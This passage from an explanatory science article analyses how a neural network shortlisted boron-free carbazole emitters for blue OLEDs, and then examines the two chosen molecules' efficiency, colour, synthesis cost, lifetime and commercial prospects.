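The example depends on several assumptions, all of which real molecules probably violate to some degree. Few molecules have a singlet below the triplet, so gaps tend to bunch up above zero instead of following a bell curve at the low end. If the average gap were 0.4 eV and the standard deviation 0.1 eV, a molecule four standard deviations below the average would have no gap. The real improvement in electronvolts could therefore be smaller than in the example.

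The example also ignores colour. If a quarter of the molecules were blue and colour were unrelated to the gap, the random sample would contain 236 blue molecules, and the best of them would be at 2.8 standard deviations. The best blue molecule among the 17,433 would be at about 3.6, and a shortlist of 50 would nearly always include it. The network's advantage would be slightly larger than before.

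The most doubtful assumption is that the network is as accurate for the extreme molecules as for the others, but the result does not depend heavily on it. If R² were 0.5, the best of the 50 would still be at about 3.8. If R² were 0.25, it would be at 3.5, and matching that by random search would take about 2,500 calculations. A mediocre network can therefore produce a good shortlist, as long as the team calculates the shortlisted molecules properly afterwards.

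The detailed calculations in that last step catch poor molecules that the network ranked too highly, but they would miss an excellent molecule ranked 300th, because nobody runs them that far down the list.

### What machine learning saved

The team ran about 1,050 lengthy calculations, 1,000 for the sample and 50 for the shortlist. Covering every molecule with a usable structure would have taken more than 18,000, so the network removed about 94% of the work. At the 500 CPU hours per molecule assumed earlier, the saving would be almost nine million CPU hours.

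The calculations on the 50 molecules were more detailed and may have taken longer. If each took ten times as long as one in the sample, the total would equal 1,500 ordinary calculations, still about a twelfth of the work for the whole library. Training and running the network on so few molecules would add little to that.

This compares the search with calculating every molecule in the library, which the team would probably never have attempted. Without the network, the team might have calculated about 1,000 molecules anyway and chosen the best. In that case, the main benefit of machine learning was finding better candidates in the same computing time, rather than saving time. A more demanding comparison would be with a faster quantum-chemical method such as ΔDFT, which might have covered the whole library in a similar computing time.

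Active learning might also have saved the Nagoya and Kyushu team some calculations. In tests by Tchapet Njafa and colleagues, it reached a target accuracy with about 25% less data than random sampling. The same reduction here would have meant around 240 fewer calculations.

### From 50 to two

According to the releases, the network predicted only emission energy and ΔEST, not the width of the spectrum or how strongly a molecule emits. The Japanese release states that the measured widths agreed with calculations, so the team must have calculated widths at some stage, most likely for all or a few of the 50 shortlisted molecules. Neither release names the methods used in this round.

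The team then considered how stable each structure would be and whether chemists could make it, and chose Cz-PAH-1 and Cz-PAH-2. Nagoya University's English release similarly attributes the choice to calculated properties and synthetic feasibility. Neither source mentions a formula or program for weighing these factors, so the chemists probably used their own judgement to make the final choice.

Such judgement can matter more than a difference in ΔEST. A molecule with a slightly larger gap and a five-step synthesis is a better choice than one that nobody can make. In the idealised example, suppose only one molecule in five is practical to synthesise. The shortlist then contains ten usable candidates, the best at about 3.5 standard deviations, while the random sample of 944 contains 189, the best at about 2.7. The network is even more useful in this case, because most of the molecules on its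 shortlist are good, so chemists can reject the impractical ones and still have good candidates left.

According to the full account in the Japanese release, the network cut the list from 17,433 molecules to 50, a factor of about 350, and calculations and the chemists then cut it to two, a factor of 25. The researchers had also decided to search boron-free carbazoles with 13 rings and to look for blue light and a small gap. The summary at the start of the release describes the two molecules as the most promising according to the predictions, but the releases don't give their positions in the network's ranking.

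## What the two molecules and their devices achieved

The team synthesised Cz-PAH-1 and Cz-PAH-2, measured the light they emit when illuminated, and built OLEDs with them. According to Nagoya University's Japanese release, the molecules emitted blue light with a full width at half maximum (FWHM) of 17 to 19 nanometres. Their thin films had a photoluminescence quantum yield (PLQY) of 93 to 99%, and the singlet-triplet energy gap (ΔEST) agreed well with the prediction.

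### Width, quantum yield and gap

Researchers measure the emission width by exciting the molecules with light of a shorter wavelength and recording how much they emit at each wavelength. *Diindolocarbazole as a Core Structure* reports that most multiple-resonance emitters have an FWHM below 30 nanometres and a PLQY above 90%. The two new molecules therefore have narrower emission than most and are about as efficient. Some diindolocarbazoles, which are also boron-free, have even narrower emission, with an FWHM of 14 nanometres or less, but they mostly fail to turn their triplets into light.

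The release doesn't state whether the team measured the widths in solution or in a film, and the two measurements can differ by several nanometres. *Ladder-type π-conjugated frameworks with multi-heteroatom modulation* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a boron-containing molecule called 4F-BOB4, whose spectrum was 14 nanometres wide in toluene. In an OLED, the spectrum was 17 nanometres wide when 4F-BOB4 made up 5% of the emissive layer, and 23 when it made up 8%.

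Researchers usually measure PLQY with a hollow, white-lined sphere, which collects light leaving the film in every direction. If 1,000 photons of the exciting light enter the sphere, 600 remain and 380 blue photons appear, the film has absorbed 400 photons and emitted 380, so its PLQY is 95%. Cho, Congrave and colleagues (2024) give an uncertainty of five percentage points for their own PLQYs in *Suppression of Dexter transfer by covalent encapsulation*. With a similar uncertainty, PLQYs of 93% and 99% would be hard to tell apart.

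Researchers measure the singlet-triplet gap by recording a molecule's fluorescence and phosphorescence spectra, converting a wavelength from each to an energy and subtracting. They cool the sample with liquid nitrogen to record the phosphorescence, because at room temperature triplets usually lose their energy as heat before they can emit light. For example, peaks at 450 and 480 nanometres correspond to 2.755 and 2.583 eV, a gap of 0.172 eV. Marques Dos Santos and colleagues note that some groups use the peaks and others use the point where each spectrum begins, so published gaps are not always comparable. Very small gaps are also hard to measure. Wu and colleagues report a gap of 0.005 eV for 4F-BOB4, and an error of one nanometre in either peak would change the result by more than that.

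The text of the releases gives neither the measured nor the predicted gap for the Cz-PAHs. It is unclear whether "prediction" means the neural network's estimate or the more detailed calculation on the 50 shortlisted molecules. Agreement with either would suggest that the quantum chemistry works for molecules without boron, but only agreement with the network would also support the ranking. Two molecules are too few to estimate a typical error for either method.

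The agreement is still encouraging. Choosing the molecules with the smallest calculated gaps tends to favour those whose gaps the calculation underestimates, so the real gaps could easily have been larger.

### How delayed light reveals TADF

A small gap makes TADF possible, and timing the light a film emits gives direct evidence that TADF occurs. Researchers hit the film with a very short laser pulse, which creates singlets, and record how the glow fades. In a TADF material, a prompt stage is followed by a delayed one. Singlets that emit within nanoseconds produce the prompt light. The delayed light comes from singlets that first turned into triplets and then back again, which usually takes microseconds or longer.

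Both stages should have the same spectrum because the light comes from the singlet state each time. Warming the film should strengthen the delayed light and make it fade faster, because heat speeds up RISC. Triplet-triplet annihilation also produces delayed fluorescence, and Marques Dos Santos and colleagues consider the temperature test only a partial way to distinguish it from TADF. Varying the laser power provides a further check. At low power, delayed light from annihilation grows with the square of the laser power because the process takes two triplets, while delayed light from TADF grows in proportion to the power.

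In 4F-BOB4, the prompt light had a lifetime of 5.5 nanoseconds and the delayed light 4.85 microseconds. The rates that Wu and colleagues derived from these lifetimes imply that only about 10% of the singlets emitted promptly. The PLQY was 82%, so the other 72 percentage points came from delayed light. In a material like this, where most singlets first become triplets, a high PLQY shows that most triplets return to the singlet state.

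A high PLQY doesn't establish TADF without a timing measurement. 4CzpICz, the boron-free emitter that glowed for only nanoseconds, had a PLQY of 98.6% but no detectable TADF. The Japanese release presents the small gaps and high PLQYs as proof that both Cz-PAHs are excellent TADF materials, but it describes no timing measurement and gives no RISC rate. The team probably did measure the timing, since the journal article's title calls the molecules TADF emitters.

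### Two devices, two results

According to the English release from Nagoya University, a device with Cz-PAH-1 came close to the Rec. 2020 blue, and a device with Cz-PAH-2 reached a maximum EQE of 35.2%. The summary of the Japanese release puts the colour and the efficiency in the same sentence, so a reader could easily conclude that one device achieved both.

Neither release gives the efficiency of the first device or the colour of the second. The English release says that Cz-PAH-1 "approached" the standard, and the Japanese release calls the match extremely close, but the text of neither gives the device's colour coordinates.

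### What an EQE of 35.2% requires

The formula EQE = γ × β × Φ × χ shows how good the Cz-PAH-2 device must have been. Suppose that every charge found a partner (γ = 1), every exciton could emit (β = 1) and the PLQY, Φ, was 99%. Then the fraction of the light that escaped was

χ = 0.352 / (1 × 1 × 0.99) = 0.356

or about 36%. With a PLQY of 93%, the share would be 38%. Any loss of charges or excitons would raise it further.

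If the same device had used only its singlets, β would be 0.25 and the EQE would be 8.8%. Perfect triplet-triplet annihilation would raise β to 0.625 and the EQE to 22%.

The calculation can also be run in reverse, from the EQE to the share of excitons that must have emitted light. Tenopala‐Carmona, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of the Key Parameters for Horizontal Transition Dipole Orientation*, report that molecules lying perfectly flat can let out up to 50% more light than randomly oriented ones. For a device on flat glass, that raises the share of light that escapes from the usual 20–30% to at most 30–45%. Even if 45% escaped, an EQE of 35.2% would need about 79% of the excitons to emit. Annihilation alone cannot supply that many, so the device must have recovered triplets in another way. This conclusion would fail only if the team had added a lens, a textured surface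 or something similar to release trapped light, and the releases don't mention one.

The four factors are not completely independent. *What Controls the Orientation of TADF Emitters?* points out that a device's layers change how fast a molecule emits, and therefore its PLQY. This effect is small for such an efficient emitter. If the device made emission 20% faster, a PLQY of 93% would rise to only 94%.

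### How flat-lying molecules let out more light

Most light stays inside an OLED because the organic films have a higher refractive index than air. If the index is 1.7, light travelling more than about 36 degrees from the vertical cannot pass into the air, no matter how many flat layers lie in between. Only about a fifth of the possible directions fall within that limit, although reflections between the thin layers can increase the share of light that escapes.

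A molecule emits most of its light at right angles to its transition dipole moment, the line along which its charge swings back and forth during emission. In a flat aromatic molecule, this line normally lies in the plane of the rings. If the molecule lies flat on the glass, much of its light therefore travels almost straight up or down, and the metal electrode reflects the part that goes the wrong way. An upright dipole sends its light sideways, where the films trap it. It also loses more energy to surface plasmons, which are waves of electrons in the metal electrode. *Forthcoming hyperfluorescence display technology* lists a smaller plasmon loss among the benefits of horizontal emitters.

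With random orientation, two thirds of the emission comes from horizontal dipoles and one third from vertical ones. If the vertical third contributes almost no useful light, making every dipole horizontal raises the useful share from two thirds to one, an increase of 50%. This matches the upper limit that Tenopala‐Carmona and colleagues give. It also leads to a rough rule:

χ ≈ 1.5 × Θ × χ(random)

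If 25% of the light would escape with random orientation, Cz-PAH-2 would need a horizontal fraction (Θ) of about 95% to reach 35.6%. If 30% would escape, Cz-PAH-2 would need about 79%.

These fractions are realistic. *Exceptionally high brightness and long lifetime of efficient blue OLEDs* reports optical calculations for four blue devices, in which 26% of the light escaped with an emitter that had 83% horizontal dipoles and 33% with one that had 93%. Cz-PAH-2's device needed slightly more than the highest of these shares. Changing the layer thicknesses or using materials with a lower refractive index might provide it.

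Researchers measure the horizontal fraction by exciting a film and recording the polarised light it emits at a series of angles. They then use an optical model to find the mixture of horizontal and vertical dipoles that best reproduces the pattern. Tenopala‐Carmona and colleagues put the usual error at one or two percentage points, and more if the film's optical properties are uncertain. They advise caution about claims of perfect orientation.

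The orientation depends partly on how the film forms. When researchers deposit the emissive layer from vapour, each molecule lands on the surface and moves around until others bury it. Long molecules can lower their energy by lying flat, because more of their length then touches the surface. A host material that softens only at high temperature helps hold them in place. Tenopala‐Carmona and colleagues analysed 203 published systems and found that the host mattered most for emitters with low molecular weight, while length and weight mattered more for heavier ones.

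Cz-PAH-2's framework of 13 fused rings is large and probably fairly flat, so the molecule could well lie horizontally in a film. The releases do not report its orientation or how the team deposited the layer.

Good orientation doesn't guarantee a high EQE. 4F-BOB4 has a horizontal fraction of 93% but reached an EQE of only 20.9%. Its PLQY of 82% explains part of the shortfall. If a third of its light escaped, almost a quarter of the injected charges must also have produced no exciton that could emit.

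### The "optimised" emission mechanism

According to the Japanese release, a device with an optimised emission mechanism reached the 35.2%, but the release doesn't name the mechanism. A common way to improve a device with a narrow emitter is to add a sensitiser, a second material that collects the excitons and passes their energy to the emitter. When the sensitiser is a TADF material, researchers call the result hyperfluorescence.

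The emissive layer of such a device usually contains a host, a TADF sensitiser and a small amount of the narrow emitter. Most excitons end up on the sensitiser, which turns its triplets into singlets. The singlets then transfer their energy to the emitter, which gives off the light. The sensitiser can have a broad spectrum because ideally it emits almost nothing.

The singlets move by Förster transfer, an interaction between the transition dipoles of two molecules. It works over up to about 10 nanometres, and its rate falls with the sixth power of the distance, so doubling the distance makes it 64 times slower. It requires the emitter to absorb at the wavelengths where the sensitiser would emit.

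Triplets can reach the emitter by Dexter transfer, which works only at very short range because the orbitals of the sensitiser and emitter must overlap. An ordinary fluorescent emitter wastes any triplet that arrives this way. The host mainly serves to keep the two molecules far enough apart to prevent Dexter transfer but close enough for Förster transfer.

Cho and colleagues tried to get the same separation without a separate host. They wrapped a boron-free indolocarbazole emitter in hydrocarbon straps and mixed 1% of it into a TADF material. Dexter transfer to the wrapped emitter was about three times slower than to a similar emitter without the full wrapping, and the film's PLQY was 63% instead of 35%. An OLED with the TADF material alone had a spectrum 88 nanometres wide and an EQE of 17.0%. Adding the wrapped emitter narrowed the spectrum to 14 nanometres and reduced the EQE only to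 16.4%. A different pair of materials reached an EQE of 21.5%.

A follow-up by the same group shows why a narrow FWHM doesn't guarantee a pure colour. Cho, Congrave and colleagues (2025), in *TADF Host Engineering for Improved Pure Blue Matrix-Free Hyperfluorescent OLEDs*, raised the EQE to 22.2% with a spectrum 15 nanometres wide. The emitter's own colour has a y coordinate of 0.05 or less, but the device's was 0.157. In the group's earlier devices, energy transfer was incomplete and the TADF material added its own broad, greener light. The FWHM doesn't include such background light as long as the light stays below half the height of the main peak.

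A sensitiser can also improve an emitter that already recovers its own triplets. In *超高清有机发光二极管显示材料研究获重要进展*, the Chinese science journalist 朱 (2026) describes a green multiple-resonance emitter with a horizontal fraction of 94%. The emitter reached an EQE of 39.6% alone and 42.2% with a sensitiser.

If the Cz-PAH-2 device contained a sensitiser, the 35.2% would show that the molecule accepts energy and emits it very efficiently. It would show much less about the molecule's own TADF, because the sensitiser would have converted most of the triplets. But the phrase in the release could equally refer to a better host or a different concentration of Cz-PAH-2.

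### How the results compare with other blue emitters

*Hybridized Charge‐Transfer Window within a Fully Conjugated Multi‐Resonance Thermally Activated Delayed Fluorescence* describes three emitters, bfDOB-BN1 to bfDOB-BN3, that show how well boron-containing blue devices now perform. The first two appear below, along with 4F-BOB4 and with NB-2, the wrapped emitter in the 22.2% device.

| Emitter | Contains boron | Width in the device | Colour (x, y) | Maximum EQE |
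|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cz-PAH-1 | No | – | Close to (0.131, 0.046) | – |
| Cz-PAH-2 | No | – | – | 35.2% |
| 4F-BOB4 | Yes | 17 nm | (0.156, 0.030) | 20.9% |
| bfDOB-BN1 | Yes | 23 nm | (0.145, 0.045) | 32.8% |
| bfDOB-BN2 | Yes | 27 nm | (0.139, 0.065) | 37.5% |
| NB-2 with sensitiser | No | 15 nm | (0.161, 0.157) | 22.2% |

4F-BOB4 has the deepest colour in the table. Its y coordinate is below the Rec. 2020 value, and fell further, to 0.025, at a concentration of 2%. But its x coordinate is too high, so its light is more violet than the standard. bfDOB-BN1 is closer to the standard overall and has a much higher EQE.

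An EQE of 35.2% is very good but not a record for blue. bfDOB-BN2 has a higher EQE, and Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper whose title reports more than 40% from deep-blue devices. The result stands out more among boron-free emitters. 4CzpICz reached 25.0% with a sensitiser, and Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper that reports an EQE approaching 30% for a blue emitter that uses nitrogen and carbonyl groups.

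Cz-PAH-2's EQE is hard to judge without the device's missing colour coordinates, because a small change in colour can accompany a large change in efficiency. From bfDOB-BN1 to bfDOB-BN2, the peak moves only from 452 to 457 nanometres and the y coordinate from 0.045 to 0.065, but the EQE rises by almost five percentage points. If Cz-PAH-2's device matched the colour of bfDOB-BN1, it would be among the best deep-blue devices of any kind. If its y coordinate were above 0.1, it would be judged against a much less demanding standard.

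### Efficiency at working brightness

The releases don't report luminance for either device or EQE at the brightness of a working display. The description of the new materials as bright is therefore based on their PLQY, which doesn't measure how much light an OLED can produce.

External quantum efficiency (EQE) counts all photons equally, but the eye is much less sensitive to deep blue than to green, so EQE doesn't measure how bright a device looks. bfDOB-BN2 and bfDOB-BN3 have almost the same maximum EQE, 37.5% and 37.1%. But bfDOB-BN3's light is greener, with a CIE y coordinate of 0.196, and it reaches a maximum of 50 candelas per ampere, compared with 26 for bfDOB-BN2. A deep-blue pixel therefore needs more current to look equally bright, so its efficiency at high current matters more.

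Efficiency usually falls as the current rises, an effect called roll-off, because more triplets are present to collide. The longer triplets last, the more crowded they become. If every electron forms an exciton in an emissive layer 20 nanometres thick that carries 5 milliamperes per square centimetre, triplets that last 5 microseconds are about 26 nanometres apart on average. Triplets that last 100 microseconds are about 10 nanometres apart, which makes collisions much more likely.

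Even emitters with fast RISC lose considerable efficiency as brightness rises. 4F-BOB4's triplets return to the singlet state at a rate of 1.6 million per second, yet its EQE fell from 20.9% to 18.8% at 100 candelas per square metre and to 12.8% at 1,000. The EQE of bfDOB-BN1 fell from 32.8% to 21.7% at 5 milliamperes per square centimetre, or roughly 530 candelas per square metre. A sensitiser doesn't remove the problem. In the sensitised device that Cho and colleagues built, the EQE had already fallen from 22.2% to 16.9% at 100 candelas per square metre.

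If Cz-PAH-2's device lost efficiency at the same rate as 4F-BOB4's as brightness increased, its EQE would be about 22% at 1,000 candelas per square metre. If it lost efficiency as quickly as Moon and colleagues' emitter, which fuses an indolocarbazole to a boron framework, its EQE would fall to about 22% at only 100 candelas per square metre.

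## Are the materials affordable and durable enough for displays?

To be used in a product, a blue emitter must be affordable and keep its brightness for years, as well as being highly efficient. Nagoya University's Japanese release describes the new boron-free materials as cheap and easy to synthesise, and says the work is expected to lead directly to displays that cost less and use fewer resources. Its background section says only that adding boron can make synthesis harder. The university's English release makes the same point about synthesis but doesn't call the materials cheap. Neither release gives a price, a yield or a number of synthetic steps.

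### Why boron can be laborious

Boron is neither rare nor expensive, but bonding one boron atom to three carbons in the middle of a rigid framework takes several steps. *The Rise of 1,4‐BN‐Heteroarenes* describes how Hatakeyama's group did this in 2016 for DABNA-type molecules. The chemists started from a commercial compound, a benzene ring with one bromine and two chlorine atoms. They replaced two of these three atoms with nitrogen groups using a palladium-catalysed reaction called Buchwald–Hartwig coupling. They then used tert-butyllithium to replace the third with lithium, and boron tribromide to replace the lithium with boron. Heating the mixture made the boron bond to two neighbouring rings, which completed the framework.

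Tert-butyllithium catches fire in air, so chemists have to work under an inert gas. It also attacks many common chemical groups, which limits what the starting molecule can contain. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) write in *Comprehensive Review on the Structural Diversity and Versatility of Multi-Resonance Fluorescence Emitters* that the method often gives low yields. *Facile Synthetic Access Towards Sulfur- and Selenium-Functionalized Boron-Based Multiresonance TADF Emitters* reports extremely low yields by the original route for versions with sulfur or selenium beside the boron. Starting from iodine compounds, whose carbon–iodine bond breaks more easily, raised those yields to a satisfactory level.

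A poor yield is especially costly at the end of a synthesis because it wastes work from all the earlier steps. If three steps each yield 80% and a final boron step yields 30%, the overall yield is 15%. Raising the last step's yield to 90% brings the overall yield to 46%, so each gram of product needs a third as much starting material.

### Boron without lithium

Chemists can now often avoid using lithium through one-shot borylation. Boron tribromide or triiodide replaces hydrogen atoms on the rings directly, and a base removes the acid that forms. Yields depend heavily on the conditions. Wu, Ni and colleagues report that one emitter, ω-DABNA, formed in 50% yield with the triiodide but 23% with the tribromide at 180 °C. Without the base, the yield was 4%. Four ladder-shaped molecules with several boron atoms formed in nearly 100% yield. *Highly efficient multi-resonance thermally activated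 delayed fluorescence material* describes yields of 40% and 42% for two blue emitters, one of them made at room temperature.

Two recent papers challenge the cost argument more directly. *Toward Narrow‐Band, Stable Blue MR‐TADF Emission* (Tirupati, Ham and colleagues, 2025) reported a high-yield, lithium-free borylation for m-Cz-DABNA and a close relative, tBu-Cz-DABNA. *Achieving narrowband deep-blue electroluminescence (CIEy = 0.04)* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported the same for 4FBN-Me. Devices using m-Cz-DABNA and 4FBN-Me emitted deep blue light, with CIE y coordinates of 0.06 and 0.040, respectively. Although these emitters were easier to synthesize, their maximum EQEs of 23% and 12.7% were well below Cz-PAH-2's 35.2%.

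A synthesis can still be long when its boron step has a high yield. *B‒N covalent bond-involved π-extension of multiple resonance emitters enables high-performance narrowband electroluminescence* describes two emitters made with a lithium-free, high-yielding last step, but the chemists first had to build a smaller boron framework and extend it with two further coupling reactions.

Still, the advantage of avoiding boron was probably modest even before these papers. Chemists used one-shot borylation to make ν-DABNA in 2019, and manufacturers already widely use derivatives of DABNA-1 in phones and televisions, so they can evidently afford some boron emitters.

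### Closing rings with palladium

A boron-free framework needs other reactions to lock its rings together, often ones that join carbon to carbon. *Recent Advances in Heterocyclic Nanographenes and Other Polycyclic Heteroaromatic Compounds* describes one such reaction, which Miura's group used to make fused carbazoles. The starting molecule is a benzene ring with two carbazoles attached through their nitrogens. A palladium catalyst removes one hydrogen from the benzene ring and one from a carbazole, then joins the two carbons. Doing this on both sides creates two new five-membered rings, bringing the total from seven rings to nine.

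The reaction took 48 hours at 160 °C. It needed three palladium atoms for every ten starting molecules and six silver ions per molecule to take up electrons. It produced two isomers that the chemists had to separate, in yields of 28% and 18%, when the carbazoles were at opposite ends of the benzene ring. It gave one product in 49% yield when the carbazoles were closer together. At that yield, making a gram of the simplest such molecule takes about 3.3 grams of silver and 0.16 grams of palladium, although a factory could recover much of both.

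A 49% yield over two ring closures averages 70% per closure. If a 13-ring framework needed four closures at 70% each, the combined yield would be 24%. But this is only one method, and Wang and colleagues described a mild, high-yield synthesis of diindolocarbazoles. The boron route also usually begins with a palladium coupling, so both families generally require the metal.

The cost of Cz-PAH-1 and Cz-PAH-2 depends on how they are synthesized, which the releases do not describe. The chemists considered ease of synthesis when they chose from the shortlist, so there is reason to expect a workable route. But a route that works for a few hundred milligrams may not be cheap by the kilogram.

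### From the flask to the panel

An emitter also must be very pure, because impurities can trap charges and start damaging reactions. Manufacturers commonly purify OLED materials by sublimation, heating the solid in a vacuum until it turns to vapour and letting the vapour condense elsewhere. Large flat molecules stick together strongly, so they need more heat to vaporise. They also tend to dissolve poorly, which makes them harder to purify in a solvent.

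Most factories then evaporate the material again to deposit it on the panel. A 13-ring Cz-PAH framework weighs roughly 650 atomic mass units before any side groups, compared with 420 for DABNA-1. 이 (2026) reports in *로오딘, 'ZETPLEX' 기술 국제적 평가…청색 인광 OLED 상용화 분수령 넘었다* that the South Korean company Lordin had trouble with large blue phosphorescent molecules, which decomposed at the high temperature needed to deposit them. Lordin says a redesign has lowered the deposition temperature by about 50 degrees and solved the problem.

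Fused rings can survive considerable heat. The two emitters made by successive boron steps did not lose 5% of their weight until they reached 479 and 518 °C. But such tests are usually brief, and a production line keeps material hot for long periods. The American company Universal Display lists resistance to prolonged heat in a high vacuum among its requirements for blue materials. The releases do not describe how the Cz-PAHs behave when heated.

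A panel contains very little emitter, so the price per gram matters less than it might seem. An emissive layer 50 nanometres thick weighs about 60 milligrams per square metre. Marques Dos Santos and colleagues describe films that are 3% emitter by weight and the rest host material. At that concentration, a square metre of the layer contains about 1.8 milligrams of emitter.

Suppose the emitter costs $1,000 a gram and 90% of the vapour misses the panel. A phone display of 100 square centimetres would use 18 cents' worth of emitter, and a 65-inch television about $21 worth, for each blue layer. Halving the emitter's price would barely change the cost of a phone, but it could matter for a large television. The host and the other layers would add to the television's cost.

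The claim about saving resources is also weaker than it seems, because conventional blue pixels contain no iridium. Iridium is scarce. *The Blue Problem* (Tankelevičiūtė, Samuel and Zysman-Colman, 2024) puts the abundance of noble metals at around a thousandth of a part per million of the Earth's crust, and notes that there is no established way to recycle them from old displays. But replacing the emitter in conventional blue pixels with a Cz-PAH would save no iridium, and the red and green pixels would still use it. A Cz-PAH would save scarce metal only in comparison with a future blue pixel based on iridium or platinum, and only if it didn't need a sensitiser containing one of those metals.

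### How long a blue pixel lasts

To measure operating lifetime, researchers run an OLED at a constant current and record how its brightness falls. T95 is the time the brightness takes to drop to 95% of its starting value, and T90, T80 and T50 are the times for larger drops. Small losses matter in a display because the colours age at different rates. If the blue pixels in one area have dimmed by a few per cent, white looks yellowish there and an old image may remain faintly visible (burn-in).

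Lifetimes also depend on the starting brightness. *Highly Efficient and Stable Blue Organic Light‐Emitting Diodes* converts between levels with the formula

T(L₁) = T(L₂) × (L₂/L₁)ⁿ

where L₁ and L₂ are the two brightnesses and n is 1.7. A T95 of 13 hours at 1,000 candelas per square metre becomes about 650 hours at 100. A lifetime without a brightness beside it is therefore almost meaningless.

Long-lived triplets cause much of the damage in efficient blue devices, because their collisions can put enough energy on one molecule to break it. Tankelevičiūtė and colleagues explain that the collision rate grows with the square of the exciton concentration. If triplets last twice as long, there are about twice as many of them at any moment and roughly four times as many collisions. The fragments can then trap charges or take energy from intact molecules. *Improved Efficiency and Lifetime of Deep‐Blue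 Hyperfluorescent Organic Light‐Emitting Diode* adds that bonds also break in the layers next to the emissive layer, so a stable emitter alone does not guarantee a durable device.

In *Unicolored phosphor-sensitized fluorescence for efficient and stable blue OLEDs*, Heimel, Mondal and colleagues (2018) directly tested how exciton lifetime affects device lifetime. They mixed a phosphorescent emitter with a fluorescent one of the same colour, which gave the excitons a faster way to emit. As they varied the amount of fluorescent emitter, the device's lifetime increased in proportion to how much the decay time shortened. Their best sky-blue device had a T80 of 320 hours at 1,000 candelas per square metre.

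Published lifetimes are hard to compare because groups stop their tests at different points. The table converts some of them to a common scale, using the formula above and assuming that brightness falls exponentially. The figures for HDT-1 and DBA-DI come from *Modified t-butyl in tetradentate platinum (II) complexes enables exceptional lifetime*, and the figure for ν-DABNA-M-B-Mes comes from UBI Research's *Kyoto University-JNC joint research team innovates next-generation deep blue OLED materials*. The figures for ν-DABNA and 33PCX come from the paper with the conversion formula.

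| Blue device | Reported lifetime | Approximate T95 at 1,000 cd/m² |
|---|---|---|
| 4CzpICz, boron-free, no sensitiser | T90 of 5.8 hours at 1,000 | 3 hours |
| ν-DABNA-M-B-Mes, phosphorescent sensitiser | T80 over 1,000 hours at 100 | over 5 hours |
| 33PCX, TADF | T95 of 13 hours at 1,000 | 13 hours |
| ν-DABNA, TADF sensitiser | T95 of 18 hours at 1,000 | 18 hours |
| HDT-1, TADF | T95 of 29 hours at 1,000 | 29 hours |
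| tBu-Cz-DABNA, TADF | T90 of 81 hours at 1,000 | 39 hours |
| DBA-DI, TADF | T50 of 540 hours at 1,000 | 40 hours |
| Heimel and colleagues, phosphorescent sensitiser | T80 of 320 hours at 1,000 | 74 hours |

OLEDs often fade fastest at first, so the figures converted from T80 and T50 are probably too high. It is also easier to make a long-lasting device in greenish blue than in deep blue. Tirupati and colleagues count the tBu-Cz-DABNA device among the longest-lived blue fluorescent devices with a colour y coordinate of 0.10 or less. Its EQE in the lifetime test was only 8.95%, compared with a maximum of 26%.

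Even 40 hours is short for a phone. Blue contributes about 6% of the brightness of Rec. 2020 white, so a white screen at 500 candelas per square metre needs an average of 30 from blue. If blue pixels cover a fifth of the screen and a polariser absorbs half their light, each has to run at about 300. At that brightness, a T95 of 40 hours becomes roughly 310, or just over 100 days at three hours a day. Ordinary images are darker than a white screen, so the pixels would last longer in normal use. But *Liquid crystal display and organic light-emitting diode display*, a 2018 review, puts expected use at two or three years for a phone and more than 30,000 hours for a television.

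The releases report no operating lifetime for either Cz-PAH device, and the molecules' structures provide mixed evidence about durability. Cz-PAHs have no fragile metal bonds, and each contains at least one carbazole unit, which Tirupati and colleagues used specifically to strengthen weak carbon–nitrogen bonds. However, slow triplet conversion is common among boron-free emitters, and 4CzpICz, which also contains fused carbazoles, has the shortest lifetime in the table.

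Another boron-free emitter, DIDCz-tBu, lasted longer, but in a less efficient device. *Achieving Narrowband and Stable Pure Blue Organic Light‐Emitting Diodes* reports an EQE of 22.3% with a TADF sensitiser and 8.87% with triplet-triplet annihilation, and the long T95 was measured in the annihilation device.

### Efficient blue in late 2026

Most OLED products still use fluorescent blue, according to UDC's *SID Display Week 2026 Expanding the Future of OLED Innovation*. UDC sells phosphorescent materials, so it has reason to point this out, but it has also been too optimistic about how soon this would change. In February 2022, Display Daily's *UDC Breaks Cover on new OLED Blue* reported the company's forecast that displays using phosphorescent materials for all three colours would reach the market in 2024. In 2026, BGR's *The Final Missing Piece For Long-Lasting OLED Displays Might Be Coming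 Soon* said that widespread commercialisation had yet to happen.

UDC claims that the lifetime of its blue phosphorescent materials has increased 13-fold over the past few years and their efficiency threefold, but it does not give the lifetime in hours or a launch date. It also estimates that phosphorescent blue could make a panel up to about 25% more efficient. This is plausible, because if blue uses half the panel's energy and its internal efficiency rises from 62.5% to 100%, the panel needs about 19% less power, which makes it 23% more efficient. A TADF emitter that recovered every triplet could save as much.

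LG Display claims in *Final Step to Achieving “Dream OLED”* (2025) that the hybrid panel it tested on a production line is about as stable as existing ones, partly because of the fluorescent layer. The company also says phosphorescence needs a quarter as much power as fluorescence, but the panel saves only about 15%.

Lordin claims a lifetime about 60% longer than that of traditional blue phosphorescent devices, but it is unclear which devices the company means, according to OLED-Info's *LORDIN has verified the commercial feasibility of its blue phosphorescence OLED emitter*.

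TCL CSOT has gone furthest in showing finished panels. Besides the phone display it exhibited in November 2026, it has a 2.86-inch camera display and a 10.95-inch tablet panel, according to 快科技. All three belong to its blue phosphorescence range. The company claims a 30% power saving, which is more than the 19% estimated above. The higher figure could be right if the older blue pixel had an internal efficiency of only about 40%, or if TCL also improved other parts of the panel. The article gives no lifetime or sale date.

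Manufacturers can also make a short-lived blue last longer by adding another layer of it. iClarified's *LG Display Developing Five-Layer OLED Panel to Combat Burn-In for Future iMac* (2026) reports that LG Display is working on a panel with a third blue layer. When three layers produce the same light as two did, each runs at two thirds of its former brightness, which roughly doubles the lifetime if n is 1.7. The extra layer adds material and raises the voltage, so it does little to save power.

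Demand for purer colour may help narrow-band emitters such as the Cz-PAHs more than their price does. TechNews' *蘋果將導入未來顯示色彩基準，加速重構 OLED 發光材料體系* (2026), citing the market researcher TrendForce, reports that Apple plans to introduce OLED panels covering 95% of the Rec. 2020 colour range in MacBook Pros, iPad Pros and iMacs. Samsung has also shown some interest in boron-free blue emitters, since one of its research institutes contributed to *Diindolocarbazole as a Core Structure*. A Cz-PAH could also work alongside phosphorescent materials, as the fluorescent molecule that emits the blue light in a phosphor-sensitised panel like TCL's, if it lasts long enough.

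## How the search compares with other AI-led OLED discoveries

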